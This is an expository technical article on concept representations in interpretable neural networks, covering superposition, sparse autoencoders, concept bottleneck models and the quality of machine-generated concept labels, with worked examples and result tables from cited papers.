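# Dense and Sparse Concept Representations in Interpretable Neural Networks

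## Dense codes, sparse codes and concepts

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. A layer is a row of units, and the number a unit takes for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, which later layers use in their computations. These numbers usually mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers try to tie them to concepts, which are ideas that a person can recognise and name, such as "wing bar" in a photograph of a bird or "contract law" in a text.

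There are two main ways to represent concepts in an interpretable network. Developers can choose the concepts first and train a layer whose units stand for them, or they can break a trained network's activations into a large dictionary of parts and name the parts afterwards. The resulting codes often also differ in density. A typical input activates many units in a dense code but only a few in a sparse one. These two differences are easy to confuse, and explaining why they are separate takes a little geometry.

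### Directions and read-outs

The simplest way to store a concept is to give it a unit of its own. A layer can also store a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many units that grows stronger as the concept does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if it stores every concept this way. When two concepts with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are present at strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the layer holds the sum $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$. A well-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

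To get a concept back out, a later layer takes a dot product: it multiplies the stored vector entry by entry with a read-out vector and adds up the results. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat storing and reading as two separate hypotheses. If concept $j$ has strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$, and $b_i$ is the read-out vector for concept $i$, then the read-out is

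$$\hat z_i = z_i \langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle .$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the amount that other active concepts add to or subtract from the measurement.

Overlap between two stored directions does not by itself prevent either concept from being read out exactly. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". We can add numbers to their example by giving "cat" the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8), which overlap heavily. The read-out vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". This works because there are as many dimensions as concepts.

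Reading a concept from a model's activations is a different operation from adding it to them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". One vector is used to predict from the activations whether the subject is plural, and another is added to them to make the model favour "are" over "is". The two vectors may not be the same, so being able to detect a concept does not show how to change it.

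### Units with one meaning and units with several

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues note that many early units of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond cleanly to curves, while monosemantic units seem rare in large language models. They explain that monosemantic units can be hoped for because most layers apply a simple nonlinear function to each unit separately. This distinguishes individual units from other directions and encourages concepts to line up with them. In a layer without such a function, there is no reason to expect a single unit to mean anything.

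The distinction depends on the vocabulary of the person who draws it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, so every unit has its own concept, the set of inputs that activate it. A unit active on tigers and cars is polysemantic because English has no word for that combination. Nick Cammarata has argued that many ordinary units that look mixed detect one coherent pattern. But for someone who has to label units, human vocabulary is what matters.

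### Superposition

In superposition, a layer stores more concept directions than it has dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so the method used for "cat" and "happy" no longer works for all of them at once. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as one explanation of polysemantic units, because concepts cannot each have their own unit when they outnumber the units.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The directions also serve as the read-out vectors. The last column of the table shows the results after a ReLU, the standard nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

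| Active concepts | Stored vector | Read-outs for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so recovery is perfect. When two are active, the correct concepts are recovered at half their strength. A more elaborate decoder could still identify the pair, because no other pair adds up to the same point. When all three are active, the stored vector is zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell these cases apart. Information is also lost when the concepts are only partly active. Strengths of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 give the same vector as concept A alone at 0.5, because the amount common to all three cancels.

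A different layout would not avoid the problem. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the result that among $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(\nu-m)/(m(\nu-1))}$, ignoring the sign. For three directions in two dimensions this bound is 0.5, so no layout has a smaller largest overlap than the triangle. Elhage and colleagues reach the same arrangement by a different argument. Any scheme that compresses three numbers into two must lose one combination, and for equally important, rarely active concepts it is best to lose "all three at once".

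How much harm this does depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 95% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and all three occur together about once in 8,000 inputs. If each is active half the time, all three occur together on one input in eight. Storing the concepts in an overlapping triangle therefore works well only if each is rarely active.

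Networks can learn this trade-off through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the concepts were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

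In the pentagon, unlike the triangle, neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so some interference is positive and survives the ReLU. Levine calculates that when two neighbours are active, the read-out for each is 1.31 instead of 1. Trained networks partly compensate by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU, which removes faint false signals.

### How many concepts fit

Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Levine notes that the number of directions with pairwise overlaps below some small threshold grows exponentially with the dimension. The main constraint on a layer is the number of concepts active at once, because their interference adds up.

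Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs if plain dot products are to recover $m$ concepts, with at most $k$ active at once, to within a fixed error. They proved that a number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ suffices and that nearly as many are necessary. The square comes from their demand that the read-out work for every possible combination, including the unlucky one in which all $k$ interferences push the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxed that demand. For directions drawn at random and a given set of active concepts, interferences mostly cancel, and $d$ need only grow like $k \log m$. Without noise, the condition is

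$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. With 10,000 concepts, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, that comes to about 116 dimensions for each active concept, or some 1,160 for ten.

The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. A designer concerned about rare combinations, as in a safety monitor, has reason to prefer the pessimistic figure. Also, the directions in trained networks are not drawn at random.

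Interference between concepts can sometimes be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Related words ended up with overlapping directions, which helped because "December" strengthened the read-out for "Christmas", and that is usually correct. The effect was most prominent when the compression was tight or when training penalised large weights. The benefit depends on the usual correlations holding, and Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as a case where they don't.

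Real language models distinguish tens of thousands of word pieces using at most a few thousand dimensions, too few to give each piece its own. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vectors for word pieces in the final layer overlapped, and the average squared overlap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension, as geometry predicts when vectors far outnumber dimensions. This is good evidence of superposition for word pieces, but only indirect evidence for abstract concepts in the middle of a network, since nobody has a list of those concepts to count.

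### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores many overlapping directions and uses few at a time, one can try to recover them from recorded activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network trained to do that. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a feature, with a direction and an activation, and it has no name until someone gives it one. (Research papers often use "feature" for the stored concepts too, which blurs what a network contains with what an SAE finds.)

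The computation has two steps. First an encoder takes the activation vector $x$, subtracts a constant vector, computes one dot product per feature, adds a constant to each, and applies a ReLU. Then a decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

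Here $z$ holds the feature activations, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a chosen weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The residual is whatever the reconstruction misses.

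The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features with a nonzero activation per input. Ordinary gradient methods cannot minimise L0 directly because a count does not change smoothly, so training penalises the sum of activations instead. This penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced it with top-k selection, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. This lets the designer set L0 directly, and in their tests it also improved reconstruction at a given sparsity.

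Suppose an SAE with such an encoder has learned exactly the directions of A, B and C in the triangle. Given A alone, it returns activations of 1, 0 and 0 and a perfect reconstruction. Given A and B, it returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction has half the correct length. The activations are wrong even though the dictionary is correct, because the encoder computes them in a single pass. Running the remaining half through the encoder adds 0.25 to the activations of A and B, the next pass adds 0.125, and both approach the correct value of 1. Vompa proposes SAEs that refine their estimates through repeated passes like these. A network with many layers could in principle do the same, in which case it may use concepts that a one-pass SAE cannot separate.

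SAEs have grown quickly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted readable features from a one-layer language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

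The residual can matter a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

A good reconstruction from few features does not prove that the features are real parts of the network's computation. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, which could assign one to every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. Levine asks more generally whether an SAE recovers what the network uses or imposes convenient coordinates of its own. Mathematical guarantees exist for codes that are exactly sparse and whose active sets are well spread, but real concepts tend to occur together, which breaks the second condition. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions*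 that the choice of encoder also matters. A ReLU encoder suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while a top-k encoder suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions, and each misses concepts laid out differently.

### The concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts a set of named concepts from its input and then computes its output from those predictions. The predictions form the concept layer, whose units get their meaning from labels during training.

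### Three meanings of "dense"

The word "dense" has at least three uses in this field, and a claim about one need not hold for another.

In the first sense, a code is dense if many units are active on one input. This kind of density is the one that matters for superposition, and L0 measures it.

In the second sense, a unit is dense if it is active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant almost everywhere in a text. To test whether such features were an accident of SAE training, the team removed the subspace they span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and trained a new SAE on what remained. Almost no dense features appeared. Doing the same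 with an equal number of rarer features had no such effect, which suggests that the density comes from the language model itself.

Some of these features are also hard to name. One pair seemed to separate "casino facts" from "looking for a buyer" in one text, and "healthcare" from "press conference" in another. A feature whose subject changes from text to text has a function but may not represent a fixed concept.

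The first two senses are linked because the shares of inputs on which each feature is active add up to L0, the average number of features active per input. In the largest Claude SAE, fewer than 300 of 34 million features are active at once, so the average feature is active on less than one token in 100,000. A few features can be active on half of all inputs while the code as a whole stays sparse. But if 512 of 2,048 features must be active on every input, a setting that Gao and colleagues tried, the average feature is active on a quarter of all inputs, and most features can hardly be specific.

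In the third use, a representation is dense if it has few dimensions in total, so each must carry a lot of information. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, contrasts the classic autoencoder, which compresses its input into far fewer numbers, with the SAE, which may have more dimensions than its input as long as few are nonzero. Both small and large codes can be sparse or dense in the first sense. The terms "dense code" and "sparse code" are clearest when they refer only to how many units are active on one input.

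### Named or discovered is a separate question

Whether a code is dense says nothing about where its concepts came from. All four combinations exist.

| | Dense code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| **Named in advance** | Concept bottleneck with a score for every concept | Record of which words on a fixed list occur in a text |
| **Discovered from data** | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder |

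The usual concept bottleneck belongs in the top left. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write its concept scores as $\hat c = \sigma(a W_c^\top + b_c)$, where $a$ is the activation vector, the rows of $W_c$ are the concept directions, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so a layer with 100 concepts has an L0 of 100 on every input, even when 95 of the scores are close to zero. Comparing its sparsity with an SAE's requires choosing a threshold below which a score counts as inactive, and the result depends on that choice.

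The word records of Prieto and colleagues are an example of the top right. Their list held 10,000 frequent words, and each unit is 1 if its word occurs in the passage and 0 otherwise. A passage of 200 words can therefore switch on at most 200 units. Every unit has a name before training, but the names are crude. The unit for "sun" marks only the word, so it stays at zero for a paragraph about daylight that doesn't contain the word.

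Principal components, at the bottom left, are the directions along which data vary most. A program finds them without labels, and a typical input has some nonzero amount of every one. They can still be informative. When Prieto and colleagues took the first two components of the units for the twelve months, the months formed a circle in calendar order. The circle is easy to read, but either component alone is much harder to name, which is the common complaint about codes of this kind.

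Rocchi and colleagues argue that the concept bottleneck and the SAE, at opposite corners of the table, are more similar than they look. Both learn a set of directions and describe each input by non-negative amounts of them. The concept bottleneck learns its directions from human labels, while the SAE learns them through reconstruction. But the standard versions also differ in sparsity, so comparing them changes two things at once. If the SAE's units are easier to interpret, it may be because the SAE found its own concepts or because few of them are active at a time. Separating the two explanations requires a third system from one of the other corners, such as a layer of named concepts that permits only a few to be active.

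## Training a layer of named concepts

To train a concept bottleneck, developers need examples labelled with both the right output and the right value of every named concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure that most later work builds on in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had already built face and animal recognisers on named attributes by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that modern networks could make their predictions from named concepts with little loss of accuracy, and that people could then correct the concept values while using the model.

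### Two maps and two losses

The model applies two functions in sequence. The first, $g$, maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept predictions, $\hat c = g(x)$. The second, $f$, maps those predictions to the output, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. Since $f$ receives nothing else, the input can affect the output only through these $k$ numbers. Developers can convert an existing network by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and adding a loss (a measure of error that training reduces) for each concept.

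The concept loss $L_{C_j}$ compares the prediction for concept $j$ with its label, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the output with the right answer. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of using them.

Independent training fits $g$ and $f$ separately, and $f$ learns from the true concept labels. It receives predictions from $g$ only once the model is in use. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the predictions that $g$ makes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

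$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ near zero this is an ordinary network whose units can mean anything. With a very large $\lambda$ it approaches sequential training.

Independent training suits a model whose concept values people will often correct, because $f$ has learned to predict from true values. However, $f$ isn't trained on the output of $g$, so it can't learn to adjust for the mistakes $g$ makes. Under sequential training it can, for example by giving beak length little weight if $g$ often gets it wrong. Joint training also lets the task change the concepts, which can make the output more accurate but can make the units match their labels less closely. *Towards learning to explain with concept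 bottleneck models* (2022) notes that under both joint and sequential training, information beyond the named concept can leak into its unit.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose that $f$ is linear and computes the score of one bird species from three concepts. For some photograph, the activations are 0.9 for "red breast", 0.2 for "hooked beak" and 0.7 for "brown wing", and the weights are 2, −1 and 1. The score is

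$$2 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.7 = 2.3 .$$

A user looks at the photograph, sees that the beak is clearly hooked, and sets the second activation to 1. The score becomes

$$2 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.7 = 1.5 .$$

The species' score drops by 0.8, which is the change in the activation times the size of the weight. If another species had a score of 1.9 that did not depend on the beak, the prediction would switch to that species without any retraining.

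Such an intervention changes a number in the model without changing anything in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its estimate of the arthritis.

In sequential and joint models, $f$ usually reads the raw score of each yes/no concept, before the sigmoid squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This complicates interventions, because a raw score has no natural value for "present" or "absent". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also trained a joint model in which $f$ read the probabilities instead. Interventions worked better on it, but its error without interventions was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that read raw scores.

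### The knee and bird experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays on a four-level scale. The data held 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify a bird's species from a photograph, using CUB, a public set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The team adapted standard image networks for $g$. They used a small three-layer network for $f$ on the knee task and a single linear layer on the bird task.

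| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(The knee column gives the root mean square error. The ordinary network had no concept labels in training, so the team fitted linear read-outs to its activations afterwards to measure its concept errors.)

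On the knee data, the bottleneck did not increase error, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. It raised error on the bird data, but joint training removed most of the increase. Reading concepts out of a finished network produced almost three times as many errors (last column), which favours naming concepts before training.

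A calculation by Koh and colleagues for a simple linear case suggests when a bottleneck should help. Take $k$ concepts and $d$ input dimensions, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by that of the noise in the output. The excess error of an independent bottleneck, relative to a model without one, is then at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

as the training set grows. For 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as output noise, this comes to 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the output, it rises to about 0.5. The benefit therefore depends on having a few concepts with clean labels.

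To test interventions, the team replaced predicted concepts with their recorded values, as a perfectly reliable user would. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, as expected from its training. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when given the true values, because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. High concept accuracy did not guarantee useful interventions. Replacing the three-layer $f$ with a linear one made corrections less effective on the knee task, although concept accuracy stayed about the same, and the team could not explain why.

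Correcting concepts on the bird data also helped, though a large gain required correcting several groups of them. These results are optimistic because all birds of a species share the same recorded concept values, so correcting every concept comes close to telling the model the species.

The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, pairing each species with one type of scene in training and changing the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint and independent models misidentified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so no concept was tied to one background. But the lower error rate is still poor, and the protection depends on which concepts the developers choose.

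More recent models still benefit from corrections. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that raising the activations of concepts known to be present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the bird images. Accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5% in a control that broke the match between names and units, so the gain came from correcting the right units.

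### Labels from people

Even expert labels involve decisions that shape what a unit learns. Two radiologists graded each knee for arthritis, but only one assessed most of the concepts. Radiologists had assessed most concepts only in patients with signs of arthritis in at least one knee, so the researchers recorded those concepts as zero for everyone else. They also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. As a result, the model has no unit for cysts, even when an X-ray clearly shows one.

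The bird labels came from crowdworkers without special knowledge of birds, and one person supplied each label. Some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wing", every photograph of a crow got it. They then kept the 112 of 312 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

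The vote removes careless mistakes but introduces other errors, because it gives every image of a species the same labels. Males, females and young birds of one species can look different, and a branch can hide a wing. A unit called "black wing" therefore learns partly whether a bird belongs to a species that usually has black wings. A concept error of 3% on these labels measures agreement with the species' typical traits, which is easier to achieve than an accurate description of the individual bird.

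### Lists from a language model, scores from an image-text model

Few tasks come with concept labels. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 used GPT-3, an early large language model, instead of an expert to list the concepts, and CLIP instead of an annotator to label images with them. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where the dot product of an image's vector and a phrase's vector indicates how well the two match.

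For Label-free CBM, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then removed phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images. CLIP scored every training image against every remaining concept. The team trained a linear layer on top of an existing image network so that the activations of each unit across the images, $q_i$, followed the CLIP scores for its concept, $P_i$. The measure of agreement was

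$$\mathrm{sim}_i = \frac{\bar q_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_i^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_i^{\,3}\rVert \, \lVert \bar P_i^{\,3}\rVert},$$

where the bars mean that each list of numbers has been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing makes the images with the strongest activations count most. A final filter removed every unit whose agreement on held-out images was below 0.45.

The output layer was sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet the model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. On the birds it reached 74.3% against 76.7%. Users could also correct single concepts. The model classified one photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, with an activation of 2.70 for "a hat", and setting that activation to zero produced the right answer. Finding the unit to correct gets harder as the number of concepts grows, and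 *Chat-CBM* (2025) calls it impractical for models with hundreds or thousands of them.

LaBo, the method of Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, relies on CLIP even more directly. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model split them into short phrases, and a selection rule usually kept 50 phrases per class. If $S$ holds all the phrases for a class and $K$ is the set to be kept, the rule maximises

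$$\alpha \sum_{c \in K} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S} \max_{c \in K} \phi(s, c).$$

$D(c)$ is high when CLIP associates a phrase with only a few classes, which favours "red and black bill" over "has feathers". The second term uses the similarity $\phi$ between phrases, and rewards a selected set that contains a phrase similar to each rejected one. LaBo uses the CLIP scores as the concept layer's activations and trains only the output weights.

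LaBo's advantage over a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was greatest with little training data. Across 11 image datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy after training on one image per class, compared with 51.7% for the linear classifier. With all the training images, the linear classifier was more accurate, at 87.4% compared with 85.7% for LaBo.

### How good the machine labels are

These methods were attractive because they were highly accurate on the task, but a user cannot tell from that accuracy whether a unit labeled "striped wing" detects striped wings. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked the labels and the resulting units against human annotations. They gave every method the same expert list of concepts, so bad lists could not explain the results. The images showed computer-drawn objects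 (Shapes3d, 42 concepts), celebrity faces (CelebA, 39 concepts) and the birds.

They first compared the labels themselves. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true labels it finds. Grounding DINO is an object detector that accepts written descriptions, and LLaVA is a small chat model that accepts images.

| Labelling model | Drawn objects: precision, recall | Faces: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
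|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels were worst for the drawings of simple colored shapes. People can easily tell these shapes apart, but the drawings probably look unlike the photographs from which the models learned. LLaVA's high scores on the birds may overstate how well it recognizes concepts in images, because the prompt named the class of each image before asking about a concept. LLaVA could have answered from general knowledge of the species, and such answers would tend to match the reference labels, which are the same for every image of a species.

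Debole and colleagues then compared the trained models. On the drawings, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, Label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 on the task but 0.31 on concepts, while a bottleneck trained with expert labels scored 0.99 on both. The expert-trained model also had the most distinct concepts on all three collections. On the drawings, it scored 0.99 for distinctness, and the others scored 0.28 or less.

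The 2025 paper describes its concept score as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an image with a concept gets a higher activation than an image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.31 would be worse than guessing. A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), reports 0.72 for the same method on the same images. The 2025 concept scores are therefore safer to use as a ranking than as absolute values, and the table uses the newer scores. VLG-CBM is a bottleneck trained on labels from Grounding DINO.

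| Model | Drawn objects: task, concepts | Faces: task, concepts | Birds: task, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with all expert labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.27, 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.91 |

On the face images, all three machine-labelled models predicted gender more accurately than the expert-labelled model, although their concepts were much worse. Choosing a model by task accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one less suited to explaining its decisions.

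The labelling models in these tests were small, and Debole and colleagues expected that larger ones might do better at a higher cost. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a multimodal language model label bird concepts. Its labels matched the human labels 74.0% of the time when it received one image per query, and 69.5% when it received a grid of images. Showing it reference examples of the concept generally helped. De Santis and colleagues point out that the human labels are very noisy, so even a perfect labeller would not reach 100%.

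### Why task accuracy hides bad concepts

A network can give the right output even when its concepts are meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the random layers did about as well as layers of the same size with named concepts.

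The explanation is a piece of linear algebra. Suppose that a network's activation vectors $a$ all lie in a space of $m$ dimensions, with the columns of $U$ as its axes, and that a random matrix $P$ turns them into $K \geq m$ meaningless "concepts", $c = Pa$. The original vector is then

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. A trained output layer can undo the random mixing and use the original activations as if there were no bottleneck. Longer lists make this easier, which is one reason to limit the number of concepts. It may also explain why Debole and colleagues got lower task scores on the birds than the inventors of these methods had reported. They used 112 concepts, where the original models had used from 211 to at least 2,000.

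### Missing concepts

A list of concepts can lack one that the task needs. Oikarinen and colleagues mention two snake species that differ only in a fine pattern, which is hard to put into words. Adding a concept later means retraining both the concept layer and the output layer. De Santis and colleagues say more generally that concepts chosen in advance may not be informative enough for the task.

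The clearest symptom is an answer that is still wrong after a user has corrected every concept, because the error must then come from the concept list or from $f$. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this with artificial images of robots, where the researchers know that the missing concept is the shape of the feet. Three of the tested architectures pass extra information from the image to the output, which could in principle make up for the missing concept. Even with perfect corrections of the listed concepts, none of them beat an ordinary network.

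Extra channels can help in other cases. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds unnamed channels to a bird model with a deliberately shortened concept list, and the model's accuracy rises above 90% once all the listed concepts are corrected. But, as Koh and colleagues had foreseen, an unnamed channel may carry its own version of "red breast", so correcting the named unit may not correct everything the model uses about the breast.

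### Names that the input cannot support

Concepts generated by language models can include details that no photograph shows, as well as errors. Debole and colleagues found that the filtered bird lists of both Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM contained "loud, rasping voice", and that Label-free CBM's list also contained "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of diamonds. LaBo's phrases for the Barberton daisy included "named after the city of barberton" and a scientific name that belongs to the dandelion.

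CLIP returns a score for such a phrase just as it does for "red bill". If the score happens to be higher for some species than for others, it may even help the model tell them apart, although the unit's name will mislead the reader.

This failure shows when people check the images that activate a unit most. Yang and colleagues asked annotators which of the ten images with the highest CLIP score for a phrase fitted it. On average over the 11 collections, 14% did. The figure was 23% when the phrases were chosen at random, so the rule that favours distinctive phrases led to phrases that were harder for CLIP to recognise. Blurry images in two of the collections account for some of the low percentages. Annotators flagged only about 5% of the phrases as non-visual, so most of the mismatch came from phrases that describe something visible.

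Interventions can also reveal the problem. One architecture in *Measuring What Matters* learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". If it cannot recognise the concept in images, the two vectors are nearly identical, and switching between them has almost no effect. In the same benchmark, corrections sometimes lowered accuracy when the concept list was generated automatically.

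### Wrong labels

Whether wrong labels spoil a concept depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as on their number. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied a simple concept layer on top of a frozen network with activations $f(x)$. Writing $\tilde c(x)$ for the machine's label and $c^*(x)$ for the true one, they showed that the layer learns the intended concept if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0,$$

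that is, if label errors are unrelated to the activations on average. Suppose that a labelling model answers "boat" whenever it detects water. Its errors then coincide with high activations for water, the average is not zero, and the "boat" unit learns to respond to water. More data of the same kind would only make it surer of the mistake.

To see the effect, the team used drawings of single objects, such as a red striped square, with 36 classes and known concepts. They measured task accuracy both with an output layer trained on the concept layer's activations and with a fixed rule that treats each unit as representing the concept it is named after. The rule assigns the right class when every concept is right.

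| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, trained output | Classes right, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
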